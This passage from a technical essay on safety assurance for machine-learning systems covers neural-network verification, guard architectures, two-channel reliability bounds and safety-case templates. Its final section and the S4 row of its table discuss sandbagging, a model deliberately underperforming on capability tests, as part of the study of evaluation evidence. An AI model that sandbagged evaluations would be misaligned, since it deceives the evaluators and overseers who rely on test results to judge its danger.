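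Another remedy is to carry formulas in $x_1$ and $x_2$ through the network instead of ranges alone. In this example, that gives the exact answer. It is harder when a neuron's total could be positive or negative, because ReLU changes only negative totals. The tool can then enclose ReLU between two straight lines, which loses some precision, or consider the two cases separately, which could produce $2^{50}$ combinations (about a thousand trillion) for 50 such neurons.

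### What the verification competition measures

Researchers compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). In July 2026, eleven teams' tools attempted up to 3,618 problems in 30 groups, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the two remedies described above and runs on graphics processors. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was largely built by an AI coding assistant that its developers used for two months.

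The competition's problems show roughly what is now feasible. The best-known group concerns ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions. Its networks have only five inputs and 300 neurons each. Some of the original proof attempts took days or never finished, but the competition now allows each tool less than two minutes per problem. An image classifier with 138 million parameters is at the other extreme. Some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values.

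The more a problem resembles a car's perception system, the more its proposers have had to simplify it. The YOLO problems use a much smaller network than the original, with images only 52 pixels wide. The vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The vision transformer problems allow each pixel to change by only one part in 255.

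Training a network to be provably robust makes verification easier but can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues tested several such networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0%, it was correct and α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2 parts in 255 would alter the answer. For another network, which had to withstand changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Of 60,000 proof attempts across six networks, 5% reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds.

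Verification can work on large networks, but each proof usually covers only a tiny neighbourhood of one image, so each image needs a separate proof. A sound analyser, by contrast, can cover every input to a program in one run.

### Can a proof about a network be trusted?

Many verification methods assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, so $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, the result is 1. Processors and software libraries may differ in the order they add a neuron's inputs, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each. A proof that one output always exceeds another by a tiny margin might therefore not hold for the network running in the car.

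This even affects the competition's scoring. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a problem's rules very slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers checked every counterexample with a fixed version of the software that runs the networks. They admit that the borderline cases still depend on that choice of software. The tool PyRAT aims to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

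Verification tools can also contain bugs, so two groups of problems test the tools. One group consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, which the proposer converted into networks. The other includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find, so a tool that claims to have proved the property in one of those problems must be wrong. These problems serve the same purpose as NIST's programs with known bugs.

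A high place in the competition isn't evidence of soundness. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool with one wrong answer could still rank well if it solved many more problems than its rivals. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for the extreme outputs instead of proving limits on them, and its author describes its positive results as "high-confidence but unsound". An assurance argument that relies on a verifier would therefore need much the same side-claims as one that relies on a static analyser. The most important are probably that the tool's arithmetic matches the deployed hardware and that nobody has changed the network since the proof. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, which produces a different network.

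### No specification for a pedestrian

Even a perfect verifier can only prove properties that somebody has written down. The ACAS Xu networks were designed to replace a large look-up table, so engineers already knew what advice the system should give and could write properties for it. One property might be that if another aircraft is close and straight ahead, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. Engineers can state this condition exactly because the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed.

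For pedestrians, the property would be

$$x \in P \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{pedestrian},$$

where $P$ is the set of all images that contain one. People can judge whether a given image belongs to $P$, but nobody can define the set in terms of pixels. It includes people in wheelchairs, people half hidden behind a van and people carrying ladders. If somebody could write a precise definition, the car could simply use that.

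Local robustness avoids this problem because it requires only that the answer stays the same. But a network that answered "no pedestrian" to every image would be perfectly robust. Khlaaf and Ryan also object that the size of the neighbourhood is arbitrary, and that proofs around known images don't cover the images a car will meet in future. Two images can be the same mathematical distance from the original, even though one looks identical to people and the other badly distorted. Somebody who wants to fool a car can also simply cover a stop sign. Khlaaf and Ryan couldn't identify any safety claim about an autonomous vehicle that local robustness would support. In the shorter *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) likewise conclude that these methods can't provide much confidence.

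That seems slightly too harsh. An engineer might know that a particular camera adds noise up to a certain size, and a robustness proof could then support the narrow claim that this noise won't change the answer for certain images. But the proof can't support $C_2$ without strong evidence that the answers were right to begin with.

Some properties fall between these two cases. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. No formula gives the right answer for every set of sensor readings, but engineers can specify that certain readings should give an estimate within a certain range. A network could satisfy all such properties and still be inaccurate, though a violation would be a clear fault.

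Another approach is to specify the scene instead of the pixels. One group of problems adds a second network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The tool then checks whether the estimated distance matches the chosen one, over small ranges of distance and appearance. This is much closer to a claim about the world, but the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce. The case therefore needs a side-claim that these pictures include everything relevant that a real camera might see, and that side-claim is about as hard to support as the original claim.

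### The case against trusting the learned function

Bloomfield and Rushby take what they call the dependability perspective, giving little or no credit to learned functions and relying on other parts of the system for safety. The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is that careful training, testing and analysis can provide assurance for the learned function itself. They regard the two as ends of a spectrum and see merit in both.

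Their argument against relying on the learned function has roughly five steps.

1. Some systems must fail so rarely that testing alone can't show they are good enough.
2. Assurance for these systems therefore needs strong prior confidence that they contain few or no faults.
3. That confidence has to come from a thorough understanding of how the design works and why it meets its requirements in all circumstances.
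4. Nobody has that understanding of a learned function, because training sets its weights by experiment on a limited set of examples.
5. So strong assurance can't depend mainly on the learned function being free of faults.

The first step is right for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. A target ten times better would be about one per billion miles, and a single car travelling at 30 miles an hour would take more than 30 million hours to cover a billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may expect self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers.

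Statistical testing can support reliability claims for some machine-learning components. If a component can safely fail once in 1,000 uses, about 3,000 representative, independent tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that it meets that requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this kind of argument for modest requirements, but they warn that typical AI benchmarks don't qualify because their examples weren't chosen to represent actual use. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) urges engineers to decide how much confidence each property needs before choosing how to get it. She is writing mainly about generative AI, whose statistical basis limits people to probabilistic claims about its results.

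The third step is more vulnerable. The proofs about ACAS Xu provide strong evidence that the networks have certain properties, even though nobody understands what their individual weights do. A proof can therefore replace some of the understanding if there is a specification to prove and the network is small enough. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) acknowledge that formal methods can verify networks with few inputs, but not the larger, more complex ones they have in mind, which also lack formal specifications. Tools have since improved, so the missing specification now looks like the more lasting obstacle.

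A better understanding of neural networks could also undermine the fourth step. Researchers have had some success in matching groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts. If they could show that a detector identifies pedestrians from shape and movement rather than from the pavement behind them, there would be reason to expect the detector to work on new images. But assurance would also require showing that nothing else in the network could override this mechanism. Bloomfield and Rushby say the research is still some way from providing the understanding they require, which seems fair.

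The argument is strongest for perception in systems where failures must be extremely rare, and much weaker for a small network with a clear specification or a component whose failures are tolerable. For the hardest cases, Bloomfield and Rushby want a guard, a simpler component that checks the network's behaviour while the system runs.

### The case for assuring the component itself

A guard can have the same problem as the component it checks. For example, a guard that prevents a car from hitting pedestrians has to know where they are. Without machine learning, it may be able to respond only crudely, such as by braking hard for anything ahead. Supporters of the trustworthiness perspective can therefore argue that someone will have to assure learned perception anyway.

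Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, show how this might begin. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself. A network with about 100 layers and more than two million weights takes images from a camera on the wing and estimates how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. Conventional software then steers the aircraft.

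Asaadi and colleagues start with the system's safety goal, staying on the runway, and work down to a permitted distance from the centreline and then to the accuracy of the network's estimates. They measure assurance for the network as a probability distribution for its error, using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that estimates both the error and the uncertainty of that estimate. An assessor can therefore distinguish a network that is known to be inaccurate in some conditions from one that nobody has tested enough in those conditions.

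This is a better basis for an argument than a robustness proof, because the measured quantity affects the aircraft. The example also suits the approach because distance from a line is easy to measure, so engineers can compare the network's answers with the truth, and because a small error does little harm. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, may miss someone completely without having made smaller errors that would warn of the problem.

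The estimate also depends on the data, and Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that these components may meet conditions unlike those in training. If the test images included no wet runways at night, the calculated probabilities might not apply in those conditions. The case therefore needs a side-claim that the data represent the conditions of use, much as the argument about Tim's driving needed a side-claim that he resembled the young men in the statistics.

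A more ambitious proposal is "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

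The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. The proposal is attractive for assurance cases because people needn't understand how the AI works if they can check the proof. But the proof is only as good as the world model. For the taxiing aircraft, a model would have to cover the motion of the wheels, the wind and how the runway looks to the camera in rain and glare. Modelling the wheels and wind is a familiar engineering problem, but modelling the runway's appearance raises the problem of specifying perception again.

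Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative, which seems reasonable for cars on public roads and for general-purpose AI. The approach is much closer to established practice for a narrow system with well-understood physics and reliable measurements, and the ACAS Xu proofs are already an example of part of it.

### Aviation and car standards

Standards bodies are also treating the learned function separately from the code that implements it. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. For the learned function, EASA introduced "learning assurance", which includes requirements for the data, the training process and evidence that the model will work on new inputs. Existing development assurance methods apply to the software or hardware that implements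 the trained model. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on a proposal to turn this guidance into formal specifications.

The standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint aviation standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Its early drafts concentrated on models trained before deployment on labelled examples, so they excluded systems that keep learning in flight. Developers write a precise description of the trained model, and the software team implements that description. The team can then require its program to give the same outputs as the trained model, to within a stated tolerance, even though nobody can specify what a pedestrian is. With that requirement for the code, DO-178C can apply in the usual way.

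In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in cars. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading a scene. Developers still need ISO 26262 for conventional software faults. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety argument for the AI, supported by evidence about its data, development, testing and performance after deployment. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides templates for such an argument. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full international standard.

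None of these documents gives a simple list of which evidence keeps its credit, so the table shows which evidence probably would for a pedestrian detector.

| Evidence | For the code ($C_1$) | For the learned function ($C_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean report from a sound static analyser | Full credit for run-time errors, if the assumptions about weights and inputs hold | None |
| MC/DC | The same credit as for other code | None |
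| Comparison of the program's outputs with the trained model's | Strong, if the tests are thorough | None, because the program also reproduces the model's mistakes |
| Tests on representative images that developers did not use in training | Some, if the tests run the deployed code | An estimated error rate for similar images |
| Proofs of local robustness | None | Limited to small changes to the images checked |

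The division matters when a detector is retrained. Suppose a supplier retrains the detector with a million new images and sends out new weights. The program hasn't changed, so the coverage results and most of the static analysis still apply, once someone has checked that the new weights are within the assumed range. The comparison with the trained model needs repeating. The old error rate and robustness proofs no longer apply, because they were about a different function, and the new one may miss pedestrians that the old one detected.

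## Guarding a machine-learning component with conventional software

Retraining a pedestrian detector puts much of the evidence about it out of date, so an assurance case would be more likely to remain valid if it claimed very little for the detector. Engineers can make this possible by adding a guard that checks the detector's outputs (known as run-time verification) and can impose a safe action. They can write the guard as conventional software, so the theories of static analysis and MC/DC apply to all of it.

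Suppose a neural network flies a survey drone, and the drone is safe as long as it stays over one farm. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone is nearing the boundary, or "geofence", and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. The assurance case then needs hardly any claims about how well the network flies. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example.

They say their approach closely resembles earlier methods for commercial off-the-shelf software and "software of uncertain pedigree". For example, a company might want to use a library whose supplier won't release the source code or development records. The company can't assure the library, so it designs the system to stay safe if the library goes wrong. But a guard for conventional software can often get what it needs from a simple sensor, such as a thermometer, whereas people often use machine learning because no simple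 sensor can measure what they need to know.

### A channel that may be perfect

The mathematics comes from nuclear safety. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes Sizewell B, a British power station with two separate systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software had no faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so somebody might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

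If both channels were certain to have some faults, multiplying their failure probabilities would be a mistake. Experiments have shown that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same demands, because some demands are harder than others. When channel A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so channel B is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about B. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and $p_B$ the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Both channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

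$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B.$$

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most $0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$ of demands, or one in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing the whole system would take about 300,000 failure-free tests, while showing channel A's failure rate would take about 3,000. The bound is cautious because it assumes an imperfect B fails every time A does.

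The multiplication is legitimate because B's perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next. B either has a fault or it doesn't, so once $p_A$ is known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. Three conditions have to hold:

- "perfect" means that B never has a critical failure, however long it is in service;
- perfection is a property of B as a whole, which is the same for every demand;
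- $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true probabilities.

A proof that B meets its specification is good evidence that B is perfect, but it can't replace perfection in the formula because the specification may be wrong. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

Real assessors don't know the true probabilities, and their beliefs about the two channels may be linked. An assessor who sees A fail a test might suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less as well. Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting aside a probability $C$ for causes common to both channels, which changes the bound to

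$$C + (1-C) \times p_A \times p_B.$$

They suggest 0.00001 as a plausible and cautious value for $C$, which doubles the result in the example to about 0.00002. The total also cannot fall below $C$, so if developers improved both channels until the product was one in 100 million, the total would still be about one in 100,000.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) makes no assumption about how the beliefs are linked, so its bound can be very weak. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below 0.001 and 95% sure that $p_B$ is below 0.01. The formula then guarantees only that the system's failure probability is no more than about 0.05, because the two 5% doubts might coincide, and both channels might then fail on every demand. If she is also certain that $p_A$ is no more than 0.01 and $p_B$ no more than 0.1, the bound falls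 to about 0.00006. Justifying even loose upper limits therefore lowers the bound far more than a small increase in confidence would.

### The subcase for a guarded system

A guarded system differs slightly from the two reactor channels, because the learned component runs all the time and the guard only steps in when something goes wrong. Littlewood and Rushby show that nearly the same formula applies, with A's failure rate in place of $p_A$. A template for the subcase could have this top claim:

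> While system $x$ operates in domain $d$, it stays within safe bounds $b$, whatever its learned component does.

Established theories can support the argument's main subclaim, that the guard's software meets its requirements. The remaining work is to justify four side-claims, which correspond closely to the requirements in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), which the standards organisation ASTM wrote mainly for unmanned aircraft. The standard covers any "complex function" that developers haven't assured in the usual way, including machine learning and off-the-shelf parts from the car industry. It places four assured parts around that function: an input manager to check data, a safety monitor to detect trouble, a recovery function to provide a safe alternative, and a switch to choose between the two functions' outputs.

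| | Side-claim | What F3269 requires | Standing defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G_1$ | The guard has a true picture of the system's state | The input manager checks all data for consistency, and the monitor and recovery function use only assured data | A sensor is wrong; the quantity measured is a poor sign of danger |
| $G_2$ | The guard acts in time | The designer quantifies the delays from sensor reading to completed recovery | The system is moving faster than the designer assumed |
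| $G_3$ | Nothing can bypass the guard | The switch takes its source selection only from the monitor and always passes on exactly one output | Another computer ignores the guard |
| $G_4$ | A safe action is available | Recovery output is ready when selected and keeps the system within its bounds | The action creates a hazard of its own |

To support $G_2$, the designer sets a threshold far enough inside the bounds for the recovery function to keep the drone within them. Suppose the drone flies towards the farm boundary at 20 metres per second. The guard takes one second to detect the problem and switch to the recovery function, and the drone then travels 60 metres forward as it turns. If the drone's measured position could be wrong by 10 metres, the guard has to take over at least $20 + 60 + 10 = 90$ metres from the boundary. A tailwind of 10 metres per second would increase this distance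 to more than 150 metres.

ASTM therefore makes the designer work out where the guard is effective. If $D_M$ is the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble, and $D_R$ the set in which a recovery function can deal with it, the guard covers only

$$D_M \cap D_R.$$

The designer has to keep the system within the conditions that the guard covers. For example, if a drone can navigate in any weather but can turn back in time only in light wind, the guard protects it only in light wind.

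In one of the standard's examples, the complex function is a human pilot. The US Air Force has fitted F-16s with a ground collision avoidance system that leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then hands control to an autopilot that pulls it clear. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is no longer heading for nearby terrain. Nobody has to model what disorients a pilot or, in the drone's case, understand the weights of the network flying it.

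The standard also aims to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few other changes. If they retrained a network, they could reuse the guard's subcase almost unchanged, but they would have to measure the network's failure rate again, because $p_A$ is still one of the two factors in the product. ASTM warns designers against using a guard to make up for a badly designed complex function.

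### Two Airbus incidents

Two incidents that Littlewood and Rushby discuss involved conventional software, but they show how the side-claims can fail even when the guard has no coding faults.

In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer generated correct commands but couldn't send them. An independent device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer disregarded it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. $G_3$ was false here. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers allowed the low-fuel warning to be bypassed in order to avoid false alarms.

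In May 1997, an American Airlines A300 stalled several times. One of its monitors treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and so as a sign that a data bus had failed. The aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while as they tried to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but $G_1$ was false because roll rate was a poor guide to the health of the bus, and $G_4$ was false because the reset was itself dangerous.

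This second incident was a false alarm, a kind of failure that the product $p_A \times p_B$ doesn't cover. A guard introduces this risk, and the component it guards can't compensate for it. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that either false alarms must have mild consequences or the guard must be extremely unlikely to raise one. The template's top claim doesn't address false alarms, so the main case needs a separate claim that unnecessary interventions are rare enough and do little harm.

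They also advise designers to have the guard check claims from the safety case instead of the component's detailed requirements, because the mistake is often in those requirements. On the A340, a check on fuel distribution would probably have raised the alarm much earlier than a check for low tanks. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related use of lesser claims as warning signs. For example, suppose a car should keep a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, it may have a dirty sensor, but if a whole fleet does, that suggests the safety case itself is wrong.

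### A guard that can't see the pedestrian

A self-driving car could have a guard that checks each planned manoeuvre against the laws of motion. Engineers know how quickly a car can stop, so they can assure these calculations by conventional means. But the guard needs a list of everyone's position, and in most designs that list comes from the same learned perception system that the car uses to plan its route. If that system misses a pedestrian, she isn't on the list, and the guard will approve a path that hits her.

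$G_1$ fails in this case, even if the guard's code is flawless. The input manager in F3269 can't prevent this. Range checks can reject a compass heading of 500 degrees, and comparing sensors can expose a faulty one, but these checks won't catch a street that wrongly appears empty, because the data is plausible.

The formula also no longer applies once $G_1$ fails. Perfection cannot vary from one demand to the next, but a guard that relies on recognising people will do better in some scenes than others. Littlewood and Rushby make this point about any monitored property, arguing that its match to the event it stands for can have a reliability but that perfection is the wrong notion to apply to it. Without a credible $p_B$, the assessor again has two fallible channels that may fail on the same demands.

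Even with a guard that qualified, the learned component would still have to be very reliable. The target is one fatal accident per billion miles, or about one per 30 million hours of driving. To meet it with a guard that had a 1% chance of being imperfect, the rest of the car could make a potentially fatal error no more than about once in 300,000 hours.

### Diverse perception, simpler sensors and narrower domains

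The obvious fix is to give the guard its own perception system, trained on different data and perhaps using different sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combinations of diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they see no feasible way to show that two systems fail independently. Assuming independence can greatly understate how often both fail. Suppose 0.2% of scenes are hard, and each of two detectors misses the pedestrian in half of the hard scenes and in no others. Each detector then fails once in 1,000 scenes. Even if their misses within the hard scenes are independent, both fail in $0.002 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.0005$ of scenes, or one in 2,000, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates would give one in a million.

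Hard scenes can also be strange. In one San Francisco accident, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi, which dragged them several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this.

Another repair is to use a sensor simple enough for conventional software to interpret. Automatic emergency braking can work from radar, which shows that something is ahead without identifying it. This restores $G_1$ for a narrower claim about obstacles in front of the car, but it makes $G_4$ harder to establish, because braking hard for a harmless object could cause a collision from behind. The narrower claim also leaves out many accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions. The systems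 tested met a voluntary standard weaker than the one the United States will require for new cars by September 2029, so later systems may do better.

Adding a second, different learned system is more useful when it supports a crude guard than when it replaces one. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose main system correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system would detect only an obstruction and brake hard. A second learned system, designed to be cautious, could have noticed the object earlier and changed lanes. The safety claim depends on the emergency system, so the assurance case needs to show much less about the second system. It only needs to show that the second system makes emergency braking rare enough to tolerate, which developers can measure on the road. This seems the best use of a component that nobody can strongly assure, although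 it can't extend protection to accidents that the emergency system doesn't cover.

The third repair is to limit where the system operates. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building guards for much smaller "micro-ODDs", such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. In a domain that narrow, engineers may be able to assure both the sensor and the braking. A car would need several guards, and a selector to switch between them so that the wrong ones don't cause false alarms.

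The selector creates a new way to bypass a guard. If it mistakes a city street for a highway, it may turn off the guard that the car needs, so $G_3$ now depends on the selector being right. Bloomfield and Rushby think the selector will probably need machine learning, though for a much easier task than finding pedestrians. A map and a satellite position might be enough to recognise a highway, but not to detect that roadworks have sent traffic onto the wrong side of it.

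Changing the system's task can work better than any of these. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an autonomous shuttle on its own isolated track wouldn't need sophisticated perception, so a conventional guard could protect it. The operator would lose much of the flexibility that made a self-driving vehicle attractive, but railway engineers would already know how to support the four side-claims.

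In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) turn this preference into advice for governments. They want policy to encourage assurance cases for whole deployed systems instead of concentrating on AI models, and to encourage or require external monitoring in high-risk uses. The paper is a two-page position statement and reports no experiments. Its advice is convincing for the drone and the shuttle, where checking an action is much easier than choosing one. For the car, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the guard may itself need AI, and they call for research on AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Demonstrating that would take strong evidence about a learned function, and the guard was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary. The evidence might be easier to get if the checker only had to report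 whether the road ahead was clear, without identifying what was in the way.

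## Reusable safety-case templates for AI models

Researchers have published safety-case templates for machine-learning components, such as those that drive a car or monitor the driving, and more recently for general-purpose AI models. A template can keep an author from omitting part of the argument, but it saves the assessor work only if a theory shows that the parts it lists are enough.

### AMLAS and the SMIRK braking system

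The best-known templates for machine-learning components are probably those in AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS has six stages, each with a GSN pattern that the safety-case author fills in with the results of that stage.

| Stage | What the team might argue |
|---|---|
| Scoping | The detector's share of the car's safety requirements is clear |
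| Safety requirements | Detecting a stated percentage of pedestrians at 50 metres is enough for the car's braking to be safe |
| Data | The images suit those requirements |
| Model learning | The team had good reasons for its choice of model and training method |
| Verification | The model meets the requirements on images that the developers did not use in training |
| Deployment | The model still meets them once it is part of the car |

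At the data stage, the team has to argue that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness might mean that they include people in wheelchairs and people crossing at night. The pattern is useful for prompting the team to consider such cases, but they can't use it to work out how many night-time images would make missed pedestrians rare enough. Nobody has a general theory that predicts this from the contents of a dataset.

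In *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (2023), Borg and colleagues worked through all six AMLAS stages for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. SMIRK is a research demonstrator that runs in a simulator under deliberately simple driving conditions. The team released the code and the complete safety case, which later authors can use as a worked example. They found that AMLAS gives high-level guidance and leaves each project to work out the details. Their work shows that people can complete the templates, but because SMIRK runs in a simulator, it doesn't show whether a completed AMLAS case is good evidence that a car will be safe on real roads.

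### Two proposals from 2026

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces driving actions. A passenger can tell such a car to overtake, but can also give it a dangerous instruction, such as to reverse when somebody is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two GSN patterns, one arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first but might never reach its destination.

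To support the patterns, Yu and colleagues extended the car industry's usual hazard analysis to include "safe events", which record what should happen when an instruction is safe. They then built a partial safety case for SimLingo, an existing system of this kind that drives in the CARLA simulator. They applied their own patterns to only this system and didn't compare the result with a case written without them. They plan to try other systems and to cover ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions.

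Their hazard analysis considers nine driving situations, chosen as things that vehicles normally do. These include changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, but not parking. A theory would have to explain why a particular list of situations was enough, and specify how many different ways a tester should ask the car to reverse before concluding that it will reject the next dangerous request.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is intended to cover AI systems in general. It classifies the claims, arguments and evidence that a case might use, and combines them into templates for whole cases and patterns for particular problems. Its four patterns deal with abilities that developers discover only through testing, the lack of a known right answer, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold.

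Suppose an AI system ranks companies' bids for a government contract, and nobody can say for certain which bid is best. The safety-case author might argue that the system does no worse than the officials who ranked bids before. Lee and colleagues point out that such baselines have often never been formally certified. The argument therefore needs a side-claim that the old process was good enough, and the argument pattern can't supply evidence for it.

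Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a case study of an AI system that evaluates government tenders. A case study can show that the templates are usable, but it would be more useful to test whether reviewers who had them would reject unsafe systems they would otherwise have approved.

### Arguing that a model can't do something

People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so its developer can't list every situation it will be used in. The developer can instead use an inability argument, arguing that the model is acceptably safe because it can't do a particular dangerous task, even without safeguards. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched such an argument in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, breaking the claim down by dangerous capability. They didn't claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound.

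*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a template for safety cases about cyberattacks. The person writing the safety case begins with risk models, each of which combines a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's main example, the attacker is a technically minded person with no security expertise who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the AI model can't make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice.

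Nobody can test that claim on a real power station, so evaluators use proxy tasks called capture-the-flag exercises, in which players look for a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Suppose non-experts working alone solve 10% of the exercises, and apprentices solve 40%. If the non-experts solve 25% with the model's help, they have improved but are still below the 40% threshold.

Let $T$ be the claim that the scores were below the threshold, and $I$ the claim that the model can't give attackers dangerous help. The argument is roughly

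$$(S_1 \land S_2 \land S_3 \land S_4 \land T) \Rightarrow I.$$

| | Side-claim | Evidence that Goemans and colleagues suggest | Standing defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | The risk models cover everything that matters | Threat analysis by experts and governments | Some methods of attack are secret |
| $S_2$ | The proxy tasks and thresholds represent real attacks | Trials with people of known skill; expert judgement | Evaluators choose tasks the model does badly |
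| $S_3$ | The evaluators drew out the model's full ability | Records of prompts, tools and extra training, with independent review | Attackers have better tools or private data |
| $S_4$ | The model didn't underperform on purpose | Results after extra training; trends across earlier models | The extra training fails to reveal a hidden ability |

For $S_1$, Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest risk models, arguing that a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This argument is unconvincing because models and people don't always find the same things hard. A model might fail an exercise that apprentices find easy, yet search a million lines of code for a known weakness faster than any human expert.

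A theory would help most with $S_2$. How well capture-the-flag scores predict real attacks is a question about computer security as well as about any one model, so specialists could do much of the work once and every developer could reuse it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers in a trial may not have the motives or practical constraints of real attackers. They also do not support the claim that only the choice of tasks and the threshold matter when judging the proxies.

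$S_3$ depends partly on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a long task. If a better scaffold had raised the score from 25% to 45%, the same model would have crossed the threshold. Goemans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep improving their prompts, tools and extra training until further effort barely changes the score. The developer should also watch for new techniques after release, and set a cautious threshold in case outsiders find such a technique first.

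Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, can make a good test much less informative. Suppose a model without the tested ability fails 95% of the time, while a model that has the ability and tries its best fails 10% of the time. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely if the model lacks the ability. But if a capable model has a 50% chance of failing on purpose, it fails 55% of the time overall, and the ratio drops to about 1.7. Evaluators see the same test result in both situations, so their confidence has to come from evidence about $S_4$.

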